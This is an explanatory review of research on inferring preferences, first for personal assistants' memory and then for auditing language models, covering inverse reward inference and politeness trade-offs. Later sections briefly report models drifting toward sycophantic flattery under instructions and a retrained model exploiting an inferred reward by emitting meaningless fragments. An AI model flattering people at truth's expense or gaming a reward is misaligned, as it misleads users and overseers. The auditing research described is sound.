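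Gan and colleagues prove that an accurate enough local estimate brings the whole system's error rate closer to a target than the language model gets alone. The proof assumes that the estimates converge on the user's true frequencies, which the simple version does not guarantee. The target is the error rate of an agent that picks each app as often as the user wants it. For the coffee drinker, such an agent is right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46 per cent of the time, whereas always choosing X is right 60 per cent of the time. A system can therefore become less accurate as it moves closer to the target.

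The theorem also covers users whose preferences drift. Drift leaves a lasting error in the local estimate, but the improvement remains as long as twice that error is smaller than the gap between the language model's error rate and the target. Gan and colleagues report that tests with noisy feedback and drifting preferences matched the ordering their theory predicts. In their main simulations, the combined system was more accurate than assistants that kept the history in the language model's prompt.

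Counts have the opposite weakness to PREFINE's written hypotheses. They record precisely how often the user accepts each option, but they can't be applied to a new option. A dispatcher who knows only that the courier takes B on 69 per cent of mornings can't predict what the courier will do when B closes.

### Beliefs stored with their evidence

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps beliefs in words but attaches some of the information a posterior would carry. Each record has four parts: a claim about the user, the messages that support it, the situations it applies to, and whether it still holds. For example, an instruction to use oat milk might apply to only one delivery, and a record of a taste for spicy food might include a note that the user withdrew it in message 61. A trained language model writes these records from scratch for each request, and a second model uses them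 to answer or act.

The paper starts from the standard equation for tracking a hidden state that changes over time, which is also the basis of the dispatcher's forward pass. It uses this equation only as a guide to what the records should contain, and HabitusMem computes no probabilities. HabitusMem's evidence is the whole history of statements, choices, corrections and requests.

A Qwen model with HabitusMem correctly answered 53.7 per cent of 5,000 multiple-choice questions about what would suit particular users. The best competing memory system reached 48.9 per cent. The model scored 44.6 per cent with no memory and 56.9 per cent with the full history. In a second test, assistants attempted each delivery or travel-booking task four times. Qwen succeeded all four times on 13.1 per cent of tasks with HabitusMem and 13.0 per cent with the full history. For a DeepSeek model, the figures were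 12.8 and 11.0 per cent.

Most of the gain on the questions came from letting the writer see the user's current request. Without it, Qwen's accuracy dropped to about 40 per cent. Removing the fields for evidence, scope and status and training on plain text instead lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. On the bookings, the plain-text version succeeded in all four attempts on 17.3 per cent of tasks with Qwen and 13.6 per cent with DeepSeek, higher than the full version in both cases. Keeping the evidence beside each belief makes the belief easier for a person to check, but in these tests it did little to make the assistant more reliable.

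### When the assistant takes over the choosing

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* that an assistant has to ask users what they prefer. Their agent asks before acting if it has no relevant preference stored, and updates what it has stored if the user objects afterwards. They prove that when preferences switch occasionally, an agent that receives no corrections makes mistakes in proportion to the length of the interaction, while one that learns the right answer from its first mistake after each switch makes at most about one mistake per switch.

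The proof assumes that nothing else reveals a switch. This assumption would be false for the dispatcher, who can see that the courier has started taking C. It is much closer to true for an assistant that has taken over the job, because a user who no longer orders their own coffee leaves no new record of which coffee they choose. Inference from behaviour therefore works best when the assistant does as little as possible for the user. Once it acts on its conclusions, its records increasingly include its own decisions, and the user's tastes may begin to follow those decisions, as they did with the recommender systems described earlier.

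### What training taught a model to prefer

The same methods work with a language model as the one being observed. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tried to recover what a model had been trained to value from the text it produced. They took an ordinary model and trained a copy of it to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Both versions then completed the same prompts. The inference treats each pair of completions as a choice in which the trained model preferred its own text, o⁺, to the original model's, o⁻:

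P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = σ(α θ · (φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻))).

Here φ turns a text into a list of numbers taken from inside the language model, θ holds one weight for each number, α sets the sharpness, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). This is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options. The prior on θ is a Gaussian centred on zero, and the method fits a Gaussian posterior by maximizing the ELBO. It does this over five rounds of data, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior.

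For Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model tested, the inferred reward correctly identified the trained model's text in 77 per cent of pairs. A similar test with helpfulness in place of toxicity gave 73 per cent. These weights do not correspond to named objectives, so they cannot be used to tell how much weight the model gives to politeness. They also describe only how the two versions differ, because the pairs do not reveal preferences that both share.

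The most demanding test used the inferred reward to train the original model again. With the reward from rounds two to five, toxicity on unseen prompts fell about as much as it had with the true classifier. With the reward from round one, the model learned to produce meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no insults. Pair accuracy alone would not have exposed that problem. Because the retraining used the same task and the same kind of prompt, it shows that the reward is usable there, but not whether it would predict the model's behaviour elsewhere, such as on medical questions. Bou and colleagues reported this test only for toxicity.

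They take the shrinking of the posterior as evidence that the reward has become less ambiguous, a claim that needs more care. In one comparison with Llama 3.2 1B, updating over five rounds lowered the log-determinant of the posterior, a measure of its volume, from −196 to −897, while accuracy went from about 76 to 75 per cent. That model represents a text with 2,048 numbers, so the variance of a typical weight was 29 per cent smaller. If both runs used the same pairs, exact Bayesian updating would have given the same posterior in each, so the difference would come from the approximation.

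The approximation also treats the weights as independent, which hides the ambiguity an auditor most wants to see. Suppose two features always rise and fall together. The prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 1, and the data fix the sum of the two weights to within about 0.1. Each weight alone remains uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.71, but the best approximation with independent weights gives each a standard deviation of 0.10. A narrow posterior can also be wrong, as when the dispatcher who didn't know about the courier's habit grew steadily surer that w = 0.61.

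Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty about a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. Most of this correlation follows from the formula, because the variance of a linear reward grows as a text's features move away from their average, regardless of what was learned about toxicity. The variance is still useful for detecting unusual text. When the researchers planted irrelevant keywords in prompts, the variance separated marked from unmarked outputs with a score of about 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the toxicity classifier's output instead gave a score of less than 0.6.

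### Informative or kind

Named weights require a theory of what the model is trading off. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, borrowed one from psychology, where Erica Yoon and colleagues had published a model of polite speech in 2020. Suppose a friend has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks what you thought of it. The theory gives a speaker three goals, and scores each possible remark u by

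U(u) = ω_inf × informativeness + ω_soc × kindness + ω_pre × impression.

Informativeness is the log of the probability that the listener guesses the true number of stars. Kindness is the number of stars the listener will believe the cake earned. Impression is how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to appear to have. The parameter φ describes that balance, from 0 for a speaker who wants to seem purely kind to 1 for one who wants to seem purely informative. The three weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the speaker chooses remarks by the Boltzmann formula with sharpness α.

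The following example uses invented numbers and leaves out the third goal. A listener who hears "terrible" guesses one star with probability 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars on average. One who hears "not amazing" guesses one star with probability 0.3 and expects 2.5. With α = 4, a speaker who puts 0.8 of the weight on informativeness says "terrible" 89 per cent of the time. At a weight of 0.5, this falls to 35 per cent. An observer can therefore infer the weight from how often the speaker makes each remark. The units still matter, as they did for the courier, because one goal is scored in log probabilities and the other in stars.

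Language models chose which of eight remarks to make about cakes, poems and presentations of varying quality. The researchers asked separate yes-or-no questions to establish what each model took the remarks to mean. A sampler then computed a posterior over the weights, α and φ from how often the model chose each remark. The evidence is the model's choices, but the researchers wrote the scenes for the study.

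Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI tended to favor seeming informative, and did so more when they reasoned before answering. A small reasoning budget raised φ by 0.23 on average, and a larger one raised it no further. For Google and OpenAI, though, the comparison was between different models, such as o4-mini and GPT-4o, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

Instructions moved the models' weights in the expected directions, and further than they moved people's. A model told to give accurate feedback put more weight on informativeness. One told to make the listener feel good put less weight on informativeness and more on impression, with a φ close to the kind end. Murthy and colleagues had predicted that this combination would indicate sycophancy, meaning flattery at the expense of truth. The split between kindness and impression is harder to trust, because praise both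 makes a listener happy and makes the speaker look kind, so the two weights may be very hard to separate.

The researchers also tracked two smaller open models, Qwen and Llama, during training, across eight combinations of starting model, feedback data and training method. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Data that rewarded truthfulness and following instructions led to more weight on informativeness than data that emphasized harmlessness. The starting model mattered more than either the data or the method, and Qwen stayed more informative than Llama throughout.

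Murthy and colleagues checked the fit by predicting answers they had held back. The mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. If these are errors in the probability of each remark, a typical miss is about 17 percentage points. The held-back answers came from the same mixture of models, instructions and scenes as the rest, so the check does not test new situations. It also does not test ordinary conversation, where nobody supplies eight remarks to choose from. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) notes the same limit in politeness models generally. Murthy and colleagues tried letting smaller models write their own alternatives, but the alternatives did not cover the full range from bad cakes to good ones.

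### Preferences or wording

A language model may have no stable preference weights. If its answers change when someone reorders the options or rephrases the question, the estimated weights may reflect the prompt more than the model.

Murthy and colleagues shuffled the eight remarks for every question, so that a habit of picking the first option would look like noise and lower α instead of shifting the weights. They also asked each question in three ways, about what a third person would say, what "you" would say and what "I" should say, and averaged the results. But averaging can hide the effect of the wording. If a model says "terrible" 89 per cent of the time under one wording and 35 per cent under another, as the two speakers above did, pooling the answers gives a weight of 0.62 on informativeness, which fits neither wording. The dispatcher made the same mistake when she pooled the trips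 of a courier whose weight had changed halfway through the month.

Another reply is that a response to wording is sometimes a response to the situation. People speak more gently when they want to be kind, which doesn't mean they have no preferences. On this view, the weights depend on the context, and the task is to learn how. The large effect of a single line of instructions supports this view, but it also means that a weight measured under one set of instructions may be a poor guide to the same model's weight under another. An auditor would need to know what instructions the model will receive in use.

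The Alignment Auditor partly avoids this problem because both versions of the model complete the same prompt, so any effect the wording has on both largely cancels. This makes the comparison between the versions more reliable, but not predictions about prompts unlike those in the data. The politeness weights could be tested directly by fitting them under one of the three wordings and predicting the choices under the other two.
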